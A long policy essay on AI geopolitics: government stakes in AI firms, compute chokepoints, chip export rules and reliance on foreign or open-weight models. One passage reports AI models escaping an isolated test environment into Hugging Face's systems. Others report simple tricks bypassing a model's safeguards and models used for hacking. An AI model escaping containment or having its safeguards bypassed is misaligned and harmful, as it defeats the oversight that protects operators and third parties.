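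But Furman's numbers make an automatic rescue look less likely. If construction stopped, some of the lost sales would be in Taiwan and South Korea, and the US government wouldn't bail out an American developer to protect those sales. A failed developer's models and contracts would still be worth something to its rivals. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about half a year, and most companies could switch faster. The government could let the shareholders lose their money and protect only the lenders or power suppliers whose failure would hurt everyone else.

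A rescue becomes more likely if several developers get into trouble together, since there might be no healthy rival to take over their customers. A collapse in share prices could then hurt the economy much more than the end of data-centre construction would. But Anthropic, at least, seems far from needing a rescue, since it had $131 billion on hand in late October, according to Mowshowitz. A rescue would also be unpopular so soon after voters in the midterms rejected nearly every data centre on the ballot.

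A related argument is that governments will avoid regulating AI because they need the boom to continue. The events of June are evidence against the simple version of this argument. The Trump administration took Anthropic's best models offline and delayed OpenAI's next one, even though it was enthusiastic about AI investment and was discussing public stakes. However, both restrictions were short, and neither stopped anyone from building data centres. A government that needs the whole industry can still be harsh with one company, particularly if the customers go to another American developer. A rule that forced every developer to stop training new models would be a much better test of the argument, because it would threaten the entire boom.

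### Owner and regulator

The most common objection to state ownership is that the government would be regulating a company whose profits it shared. As Axios points out, officials deciding whether to limit an OpenAI model would have a financial interest in the decision. If blocking a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% public stake would lose about $4.3 billion.

That is a small loss for a government that spends around $7 trillion a year. The federal government already taxes companies' profits at 21%, so it has an interest in their success without owning shares. The conflict would be more serious if the fund sent money to every household, because a president might worry that a safety rule would cut the public's dividend shortly before an election. This wouldn't matter much at $6 a person, but it could at Sanders's $1,000. His plan would give the public the most control over AI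 companies, but it could also make voters the most reluctant to use that control.

An independent fund with no votes would stop officials from using the shares to give a company orders, but they could still care about the share price. Altman also proposed a US-led international forum to set AI standards, which Axios thought might let the government invest while being less involved in regulation. This could reduce the conflict of interest if the forum were independent, but the United States would both lead it and own the shares.

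Other critics worry that a government stake in one developer could look like an official endorsement, and that officials might favour that developer over its rivals when awarding contracts or approving models. Taking 5% of every leading company would remove the reason to prefer one of them, but it would give the government a reason to protect all of them from newcomers.

Ownership could also give the state too much power. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan nationalisation and said it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. He feared that the government would use AI to monitor and control citizens, as China's does. This objection is stronger against Sanders's plan, which includes votes and board seats, than against a stake that only pays dividends.

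Foreign customers might object to either. The United States has long told its allies not to trust Huawei because of the company's ties to the Chinese state. Quartz notes that allies could distrust an American developer partly owned by the US government for the same reason. They might do so anyway, since the June directive cut them off from Fable without any transfer of shares, but public ownership would give them another reason to look for alternatives.

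Supporters of public stakes reply that taxpayers deserve a return when they subsidise companies. This is a good argument for the Intel deal, in which the government got shares for money it would otherwise have given away. It applies less clearly to OpenAI's offer, which was a donation rather than repayment for a particular grant. If the aim is just to share the profits from AI, Congress could tax the companies more heavily and spend the money. The government would still have an interest in the companies' profits, but officials wouldn't have to negotiate over shares with the companies they regulate.

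## Who controls access to computing power?

Even a well-funded AI developer needs someone to sell or rent it chips and supply it with electricity, and at several steps of the supply chain only one or a few companies can provide what it needs.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, whose computers could draw an estimated 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

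### From gallium to the grid

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the steps of the chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a standard measure of how concentrated a market is. It adds up the squares of the market shares $s_i$:

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of four equal firms scores 2,500. American antitrust agencies call any market above 1,800 highly concentrated. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its memory into a working accelerator. That share alone gives the packaging market a score of about 8,100.

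| Step | Who can refuse supply | HHI, from Akimitsu | Governments with authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | Chinese refiners, with 99% of output | 9,804 (by country) | China |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | 10,000 | Netherlands, United States |
| Making the most advanced chips | Mainly TSMC | No figure | Taiwan, United States |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | 8,100 | Taiwan, United States |
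| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 4,174 | South Korea, United States |
| Accelerator design | Mainly Nvidia | No figure | United States |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller firms | 1,410 | United States, and the country with the data centre |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Does not apply | Local and national regulators at the site |

The United States appears in most rows because its export rules reach beyond its territory. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment. The US government can therefore bar TSMC, in Taiwan, from supplying particular customers. A November 2026 rule kept this worldwide reach, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

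The United States is much better at keeping advanced chips away from others than at guaranteeing its own supply. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on chip tariffs says the country can't make enough chips or chipmaking machines to meet its demand.

The companies at these chokepoints rarely turn customers away on their own initiative. ASML sells its best machines to only a handful of chipmakers and would lose a lot of revenue by refusing one of them. When it does refuse, it is usually because a government has told it to.

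China has used its own chokepoint in the same way. It required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. Akimitsu concludes that these chokepoints are threatening because supply could be lost. The higher price is less dangerous, since tripling the price of an input that makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost raises that cost by only 0.2%, whereas a chipmaker that can't get the input at all can't make the chip.

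The index counts suppliers but doesn't measure how long a buyer would need to replace one. Gallium and ASML's machines have nearly the same score, but the machines would probably take far longer to replace. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores found in many countries, and China dominates because it has the refineries, which another country could build. ASML's rivals have failed to match its machines.

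### Is computing power easy to govern?

Akimitsu cites a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, who argued that compute is unusually governable because governments can detect it, withhold it and count it, and because it comes from very few suppliers. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree, since anyone who has a copy can make another. But smuggling, remote access and more efficient software each weaken some of these properties of compute.

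A government can easily detect Colossus 2, because a site that draws 946 megawatts needs power lines and cooling equipment that show up in satellite photographs and utility records. Small numbers of chips are much harder to find. The November rule applies to data centres that provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to Chinese companies. The H200, an Nvidia accelerator that American law now allows into China, scores below 21,000 units, so the threshold is more than 570 chips. Those would fit in a single room, and a smuggler can move several times as many in one operation. Remote access is also hard to detect, because an inspector can see a data centre in Malaysia but can't tell from outside whether the customer is a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI developer.

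A seller can easily withhold a chip before the sale, but usually has no way to take it back or switch it off afterwards. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that Nvidia's licence applications included requests to rely on possible smuggling fronts. If the committee is right, chips could be smuggled even through licensed sales. Rented computing is easier to withhold, because the data centre's owner can close the customer's account in minutes. Remote access weakens controls at the border but gives more power to whoever owns the data centre, which benefits a government only if it can give that owner orders.

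A licence states the number and type of chips, so officials can add up the performance of the chips they have approved. However, this total may not reflect where the chips are. The House committee's records list 879,000 chips that officials cleared for China but mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

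A fixed number of chips also becomes more useful as software improves. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year, then after three years 100,000 chips could do work that would have taken 800,000 at the start. A limit on a rival's chips would then fairly soon fail to keep it below a given level of capability, but would keep it behind the leader for longer, because the leader can use the same methods on more chips.

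The small number of suppliers is the most durable of these properties. Smugglers can only resell chips that TSMC and a few others have made, and better software doesn't add chip manufacturers. The main threat is substitution. Huawei already competes with Nvidia in China, and every restriction on Nvidia gives Chinese customers another reason to help Huawei improve, so restrictions can gradually destroy the chokepoint they rely on.

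### The end of the diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a plan to ration advanced chips worldwide. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the plan's three tiers. Eighteen allies, such as Britain and Australia, could buy almost freely. Most other countries faced caps, which they could raise by meeting security standards or making an agreement with Washington. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy none.

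The rule would have given Washington leverage over companies as well as countries. A company from a top-tier country that wanted to exceed the caps in middle-tier countries would have had to keep 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries. Seven Republican senators objected that the rule would push other countries towards cheap Chinese products. That worry is reasonable for countries that can get good Chinese chips, but weaker if China can't make enough for itself.

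The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026. The replacement is narrower but still strict. According to Morrison Foerster, it has two main parts:

- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide computing above the 12-million threshold to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too.
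- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence because of the risk of smuggling. There is an exclusion for buyers with headquarters in the United States.

Data centres linked into one system count together towards the threshold, so an owner can't avoid needing a licence by splitting a Chinese customer's work between two of them. Owners already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

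This approach avoids the legal doubt that surrounded the Fable directive, because sending a chip abroad is plainly an export. The government controls the chip and makes the licence depend on who will later rent the chip. The threat works best against data centres that want to keep buying American chips, which is probably most of them, because chips go out of date within a few years.

The exclusion for American companies also gives them an advantage. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install next door without one, as long as the exporter reports the sale. The rule may reduce smuggling, but it will probably also increase the share of the world's computing power owned by companies that the US government can give orders to.

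The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, stressed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council, not the bureau, had written the rule. Earlier that year, the bureau's head had pressed staff to approve sales to China faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Different parts of the administration seem to have had different aims.

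### A quarter of the proceeds

Nvidia's sales to China show how a company can end up paying a government to relax a security restriction. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there. It reversed the decision after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China. In late 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 there in exchange for a larger share of the revenue.

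Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, described the negotiation to lawmakers in December 2026. Trump asked for 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump decided on 25%, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Huang said he would have preferred a lower figure but called the chance to compete in China "a big gift". He also said Nvidia would pay the same share on its newer Blackwell chips if the government let it sell them.

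The US government collects its share of H200 sales to China through an import tariff. A rule that took effect on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse these sales with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they must enter the United States before going to China. The day before the rule took effect, Trump ordered a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the country but are not meant for use there, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff on certain advanced semiconductor articles*. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips as imports. Clifford (2026), in *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under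 Section 232*, links the tariff to the Nvidia deal.

The January rule also protects American buyers. Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and the exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders. The rule is stricter about Chinese companies' data centres in other countries than about those in China, and officials still refuse exports to them by default. This may be partly because it is harder to keep those companies from getting chips newer than the H200 when the data centres are abroad.

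Companies asked for permission to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and US officials approved about a quarter of them. The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. During the same period, the Pentagon was calling Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk.

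Few of these chips may have arrived. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of them in its latest quarter and left them out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). Even with Washington's permission, a sale happens only if the buyers and the Chinese government want the chips on the terms available.

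The money was small compared with what each side earns elsewhere. These sales made up about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. A 25% share would have given the government about $600 million.

Critics say the deal undermines the controls. "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips," said Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, after the first agreement in 2025. The revenue gives the government a reason to allow more exports, but $600 million a quarter is too little to change many decisions in Washington. The damage to the government's credibility is probably greater. American officials have asked the Netherlands to make ASML give up sales to China for security reasons, and that request is harder to make while the United States takes a cut of Nvidia's sales there.

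### Permits, land and electricity

Export controls restrict where chips may go, but a developer also needs a building and enough electricity to run them. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, according to projections that Akimitsu cites. A typical new power plant waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years.

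These delays give local officials power they never had over software companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) gives several examples. Ireland's regulator adopted a new policy on connecting data centres to the grid because they were straining it. In parts of London, where data centres compete with new homes for grid capacity, housing projects have faced delays. Ohio created special electricity tariffs so that data centres would bear more of the risk of building infrastructure to serve them. A company can avoid the grid by burning gas on site, but then it usually needs an air-pollution permit.

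The federal government can help companies build data centres faster by leasing them its own land. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres and power plants. The government can attach conditions to the leases, though developers will accept strict ones only if they can't build as quickly elsewhere.

Public supercomputers give a government less leverage because they are now small compared with companies' largest data centres. El Capitan, which the US government uses mainly for nuclear weapons research, draws about 30 megawatts, or roughly a thirtieth of Colossus 2's capacity. Machines of that size can help officials and universities test companies' claims, and Marciniak worries that researchers without such access can't scrutinise the most advanced systems at all. But the government could not use El Capitan to replace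 AI developers if it fell out with all of them.

A government that seized a data centre would get the chips, but it would also need engineers to run them. Few people know how to keep hundreds of thousands of accelerators working on one training run. Most of them work for the companies, and the government couldn't easily make them stay.

A company has the most bargaining power before it builds. Marciniak points out that a few buyers are big enough to affect plans for an entire electricity system and can still choose another jurisdiction. Governors who want the investment may offer tax breaks or faster permits. Once the company has spent billions on a site, it can't move the building or the power lines, and the local government can raise taxes or tighten the rules. The company still has some leverage then, because it has to replace its chips every few years and can put the new ones somewhere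 else.

### The companies in the middle

Cloud companies sit between governments and developers, and both need them. A cloud company can put pressure on a developer that rents its computing power, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, without cutting it off. When chips are scarce, the cloud company can give another customer the newest ones first or keep them for its own models. Google is in an especially strong position because it designs chips, rents them to Anthropic and sells a competing model.

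Developers protect themselves by renting from several suppliers, as Anthropic does from four. That helps if one supplier raises prices or refuses service, but it would help much less if the American government ordered all four to stop. Marciniak notes that services which look like competitors may depend on the same cloud or chips, so a customer can have less choice than it seems.

The cloud companies also need the developers. The Pentagon's joint cloud contract of 2022, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share, is worth at most $9 billion, while Anthropic has promised its four suppliers more than 40 times as much. If the Pentagon had enforced its ban on doing business with Anthropic, three of its cloud suppliers would have had to choose between the two customers. Anthropic's contracts were worth more, but the suppliers also need the government's goodwill on export licences, antitrust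 and other matters, so they could hardly have chosen freely. The Pentagon couldn't have dropped all three without disrupting its own work.

Under the November rule, cloud companies also check customers on the government's behalf. Officials in Washington can't watch every data centre in Asia, so they rely on the owners to find out each customer's ultimate parent company and computing use. This extends the government's reach, but the cloud companies learn much more than the officials do, and they decide what looks suspicious enough to investigate. Marciniak calls this kind of authority private governance. It is most worrying when the service is hard to replace and the customer can't find out why it was refused or appeal against the decision.

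Chipmakers have a similar position one step up the supply chain. Nvidia invests in newer cloud companies and guarantees some of their obligations. Kress said in November that this would continue under certain conditions, such as the cloud company having its financing in place and the computing power installed (Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026)). Nvidia therefore helps decide which cloud companies get big enough for a developer to rent from. It benefits from having many of them, since Amazon and Google design their own chips and could one day buy fewer of Nvidia's.

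Nvidia also has some power over Washington. The government wants other countries to build their AI on American technology, and Nvidia makes most of the chips this requires. Huang negotiated directly with the president and got half the rate that Trump had first asked for. But the government had stopped the H20 sales without Nvidia's consent, and in December 2026 Trump said he had thought about taking a stake in the company. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said the board recognised that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

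## What happens when governments depend on models they do not control?

A government with plenty of chips and electricity can still lose an AI system that its staff use every day if another organisation controls the model. The government may depend on the developer for continued access or for knowledge of how the model behaves. It may also find the model hard to replace because its software and staff have adapted to it. Each kind of dependence can give the developer leverage over the government, sometimes without the developer intending it.

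### Access, knowledge and habit

When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can retire it, raise its price, forbid some uses or hold back the next version. A government with no good replacement then has a strong reason to give the developer what it wants.

Developers can also cut people off by accident. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped what it believed was an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, guardrails meant to stop hackers blocked leading American models from helping. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A ministry in the same position would have to ask the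 developer for an exception during an emergency.

The developer also knows things that officials can't easily find out, such as what data the model was trained on and which safeguards failed in testing. Chesterman notes that frontier companies increasingly control the expertise needed to govern effectively. A developer could use this advantage deliberately, by telling officials much more about a danger that supports the rule it wants than about one that doesn't. It can also gain influence simply because no one else can answer a question.

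Much of the public evidence on AI-run hacking comes from Anthropic. In November 2025 the company disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in attacks on roughly 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski base part of their argument on this campaign, but they acknowledge that nobody has independently verified the campaign's success.

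A government's ignorance about a model can also hurt the developer. The Pentagon complained that it couldn't inspect Claude properly, and this became one of its reasons for dropping the model.

Habit gives a supplier leverage because switching costs money. Suppose a ministry would have to spend £12 million on rewriting software, retraining staff and getting security approval for a rival model, which it would then use for three years. If $S$ is the cost of switching and $T$ is the number of years, the most its present supplier can charge per year before leaving saves money is:

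$$p_{\text{max}} = p_{\text{rival}} + \frac{S}{T}$$

Here the supplier could charge £4 million a year more than its rival. The supplier need not have planned this, because leaving becomes more expensive each time an official connects another program to the model.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) fears that Americans are becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. It compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Removing the equipment later took years and cost billions of dollars.

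The comparison is imperfect, since nobody in China can switch off a model file already on an American server. But a firm that has built its products around one family of models will want the next version, which the developer could charge for or keep private. The committee believes China has already begun to make money from this dependence.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, write mainly about non-producing states, countries that host no frontier developer and use models made elsewhere. They report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all 50 top-ranked models come from those two countries.

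Catching up gets more expensive every year. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and 3.5 a year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost over $1 billion by 2027. A country starting from nothing would also need huge amounts of electricity, and researchers it doesn't have, so almost every country will keep using foreign models.

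Governments that depend on models they do not control can lose access in days. When the US government's June directive took Fable offline, businesses and government users in allied countries lost it too. Customers who had bought access through a big cloud platform lost it at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

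A British ministry that uses Claude depends on both Anthropic and the US government, and good relations with Anthropic do little to protect it from Washington. If Washington cuts off access to a model, it can also restore that access selectively. A foreign government that wanted the model back early might have to offer something in return, such as limits on its cooperation with China.

Attackers would be much less affected by a loss of access, because they can open ordinary accounts under false pretences, or download open-weight models and train away the safeguards. A country could therefore lose its best defensive tools while still facing hackers whose tools are nearly as good.

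Woodward and Rogoyski say that basic security failures still explain most successful intrusions. The AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection today by fixing these weaknesses than by training a model.

This danger is mostly in the future, but it is growing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that in 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65.

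The argument about access relies heavily on one episode, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge. American developers earn more and more from foreign customers, which gives them a reason to fight any restriction on sales abroad. The government issued the June directive anyway, but lifted it after 18 days, and a long ban on allies would cost American companies far more. Countries should probably worry more about a sudden loss of access that lasts weeks than about permanent exclusion.

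### Promises and spare suppliers

One remedy that takes fairly few resources is to ask the US government for commitments on access. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to negotiate published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and some form of redress if access ends anyway.

The history of satellite navigation suggests that allies won't fully trust such promises. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been allied with the United States for decades.

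A promise from Washington is more credible if the other country could retaliate when it is broken. ASML gives the Netherlands that kind of leverage and TSMC gives it to Taiwan, but most countries have nothing comparable, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski suggest negotiating in coalitions. Even a weak guarantee could prevent the United States from harming its allies through carelessness. If it had promised to consult them first, the officials who spent that Friday in June arguing with Anthropic would at least have known which governments to contact.

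Any country can use several suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. A second American supplier protects a ministry if the first goes bankrupt, raises its prices or objects to a particular use, but it offers much less protection if the US government restricts both. A Chinese supplier would solve that problem, but few Western governments would use one for sensitive work.

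A spare supplier also helps only if staff can switch to it. The ministry has to keep its software compatible with both models and practise changing over, which means paying for capacity that it rarely uses. The Pentagon learned this when it went through the slow process of replacing Claude. The United States, whose models other countries depend on, is taking much the same precautions. In June the president told American national-security agencies, in a memorandum called NSPM-11, to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

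### Running a model at home

Running a model on national hardware is far cheaper than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running one for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost a country tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Confidential data would stay in the country, and no foreign company could switch the model off remotely.

The country still has to obtain a model to run. The developer of a closed model would have to agree to install a copy, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon, and the model's updates and the chips would still come from abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners are American. A national data centre may therefore replace dependence on American cloud companies with dependence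 on American chips.

Training a national model from scratch is much less attractive. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a country with a tenth of a leading developer's computing power could eventually match today's best model. From better methods alone, the wait would be:

$$t = 8 \times \log_2 10 \approx 27 \text{ months}$$

Better chips would shorten this, and a lack of experienced researchers would lengthen it. Woodward and Rogoyski say that a determined state can always build last year's model, which looks optimistic for a country this far behind. Government testers estimated in the spring and early summer of 2026 that the best open-weight models were only about four to eight months behind the frontier. Most countries would therefore get a better model by downloading one than by building one, and they could adapt it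 to a national language for less than $10 million.

Britain has money and expertise but no frontier AI developer. It plans to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British firms is building an open-weight national model. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while Colossus 2 can draw nearly 190 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because it can't buy a guarantee of access to American models.

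Countries can also share hardware, which lets small countries afford a larger machine than they could buy alone. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, and in 2026 the United Arab Emirates financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips.

However, pooling works best when members need help at different times, as with fire insurance. If the US government withdrew a popular model, every member would want the shared machine at once. They would need to agree in advance on who goes first, or give up much of the saving by buying enough capacity for all of them.

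### Open weights as a fallback

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can rely on an open-weight model because its provider can't change or retire it. Users can also run it privately. But criminals get the same independence from the developer.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3, one of the largest such models, on 16 July 2026 and later published its weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would fit on a portable hard drive at one byte each, but Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators working together, so a government that saves the weights without buying the hardware has no fallback.

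UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together before its weights came out. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking ability and gives results from two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, from making V8 crash to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 24%. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, which the most capable models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

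The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

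At the 95% confidence level, one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The test therefore proves that Kimi K3 can complete this attack but gives little information about how often it would. The average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route in that its designers had left deliberately. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help with hacking than the models gave in the tests. Kimi K3 still attempted the attacks with its safeguards on. The institutes could run only some tests on it because of how it was hosted, and its overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone.

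A government choosing a fallback also needs to know how good a model is at other work. CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model six months older. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that many defensive jobs, such as sorting through logs or deciding which flaws to patch first, don't need a frontier model.

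### Newer models and new limits

Kimi K3 soon lost its lead to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August and which CAISI called the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to a small group of defenders in April, are both strong at building complete attacks without human help. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of them worked on Claude.

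Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found a large improvement. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leaders (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). In July, UK AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It warned that this estimate didn't predict whether open models would match the big jump that Mythos Preview made in April. If Anthropic's comparison is right, GLM-5.3 came close to matching it about four months later.

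So the fallback is getting better, but developers may stop publishing their strongest models. DeepSeek released a policy on this in December, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes its three tiers. DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control:

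- If the model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety checks.
- If it matches or beats the best open-weight model, it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval.
- If it reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek must also document a sufficient margin of safety before publishing the weights.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that an internal DeepSeek ethics committee of at least seven people gives the approval. The tiers change as other companies release models, so a model that DeepSeek had held back could drop into an easier tier if a rival publishes a stronger one. The policy therefore seems more likely to delay open releases than to end them.

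Governments could also restrict the supply of open models. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who say China might soon tighten its rules. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. In July, coalitions that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and many start-ups had publicly supported open weights, partly because defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) urges Britain not to copy any American restrictions on Chinese models. A ban would most hurt British firms that can't afford models from the biggest American developers.

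Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to download the weights lawfully while they can and keep enough hardware to run them, because a hosting service can close as easily as a developer's own website. The saved copy will keep working but won't improve, so a government that stored GLM-5.3 and never got a successor would still be using a 2026 model in 2029.

### What government testers can find out

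A country that can't build a frontier model can still learn to evaluate one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that testing models and training people to do it costs tens of millions of dollars a year. UK AISI has tested advanced systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 as "Open Frontier Intelligence", but within a week officials had evidence that its hacking ability was well short of the frontier.

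Such results can improve a government's bargaining position. A ministry that knows a cheaper model is good enough for its work can refuse a price rise with more confidence. Officials can also check a developer's warnings before basing rules on them.

Open weights make it much easier for governments to test models they don't control. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 in October and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). The developer, Z.ai, had already published the weights, so it couldn't have prevented the test. Testers who have the weights can still miss things. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

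With closed models, the testers still need the developer's help. They reach the model through an interface that the developer controls, and they may need a different version from the one the developer sells. The Kimi K3 comparison, for instance, relied on American models without their usual safeguards. Testers also have to rely on the developer's account of much of what happened during training.

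This gives developers some leverage over the people who check them. A company that disliked a published result could offer less access next time, and an institute that expected this might soften its findings without anyone asking. CAISI has stronger backing than UK AISI because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which took Fable offline. But Anthropic promised the government staff and computing power that summer, which will probably improve the tests while making the government more reliant on the company whose models it is testing.

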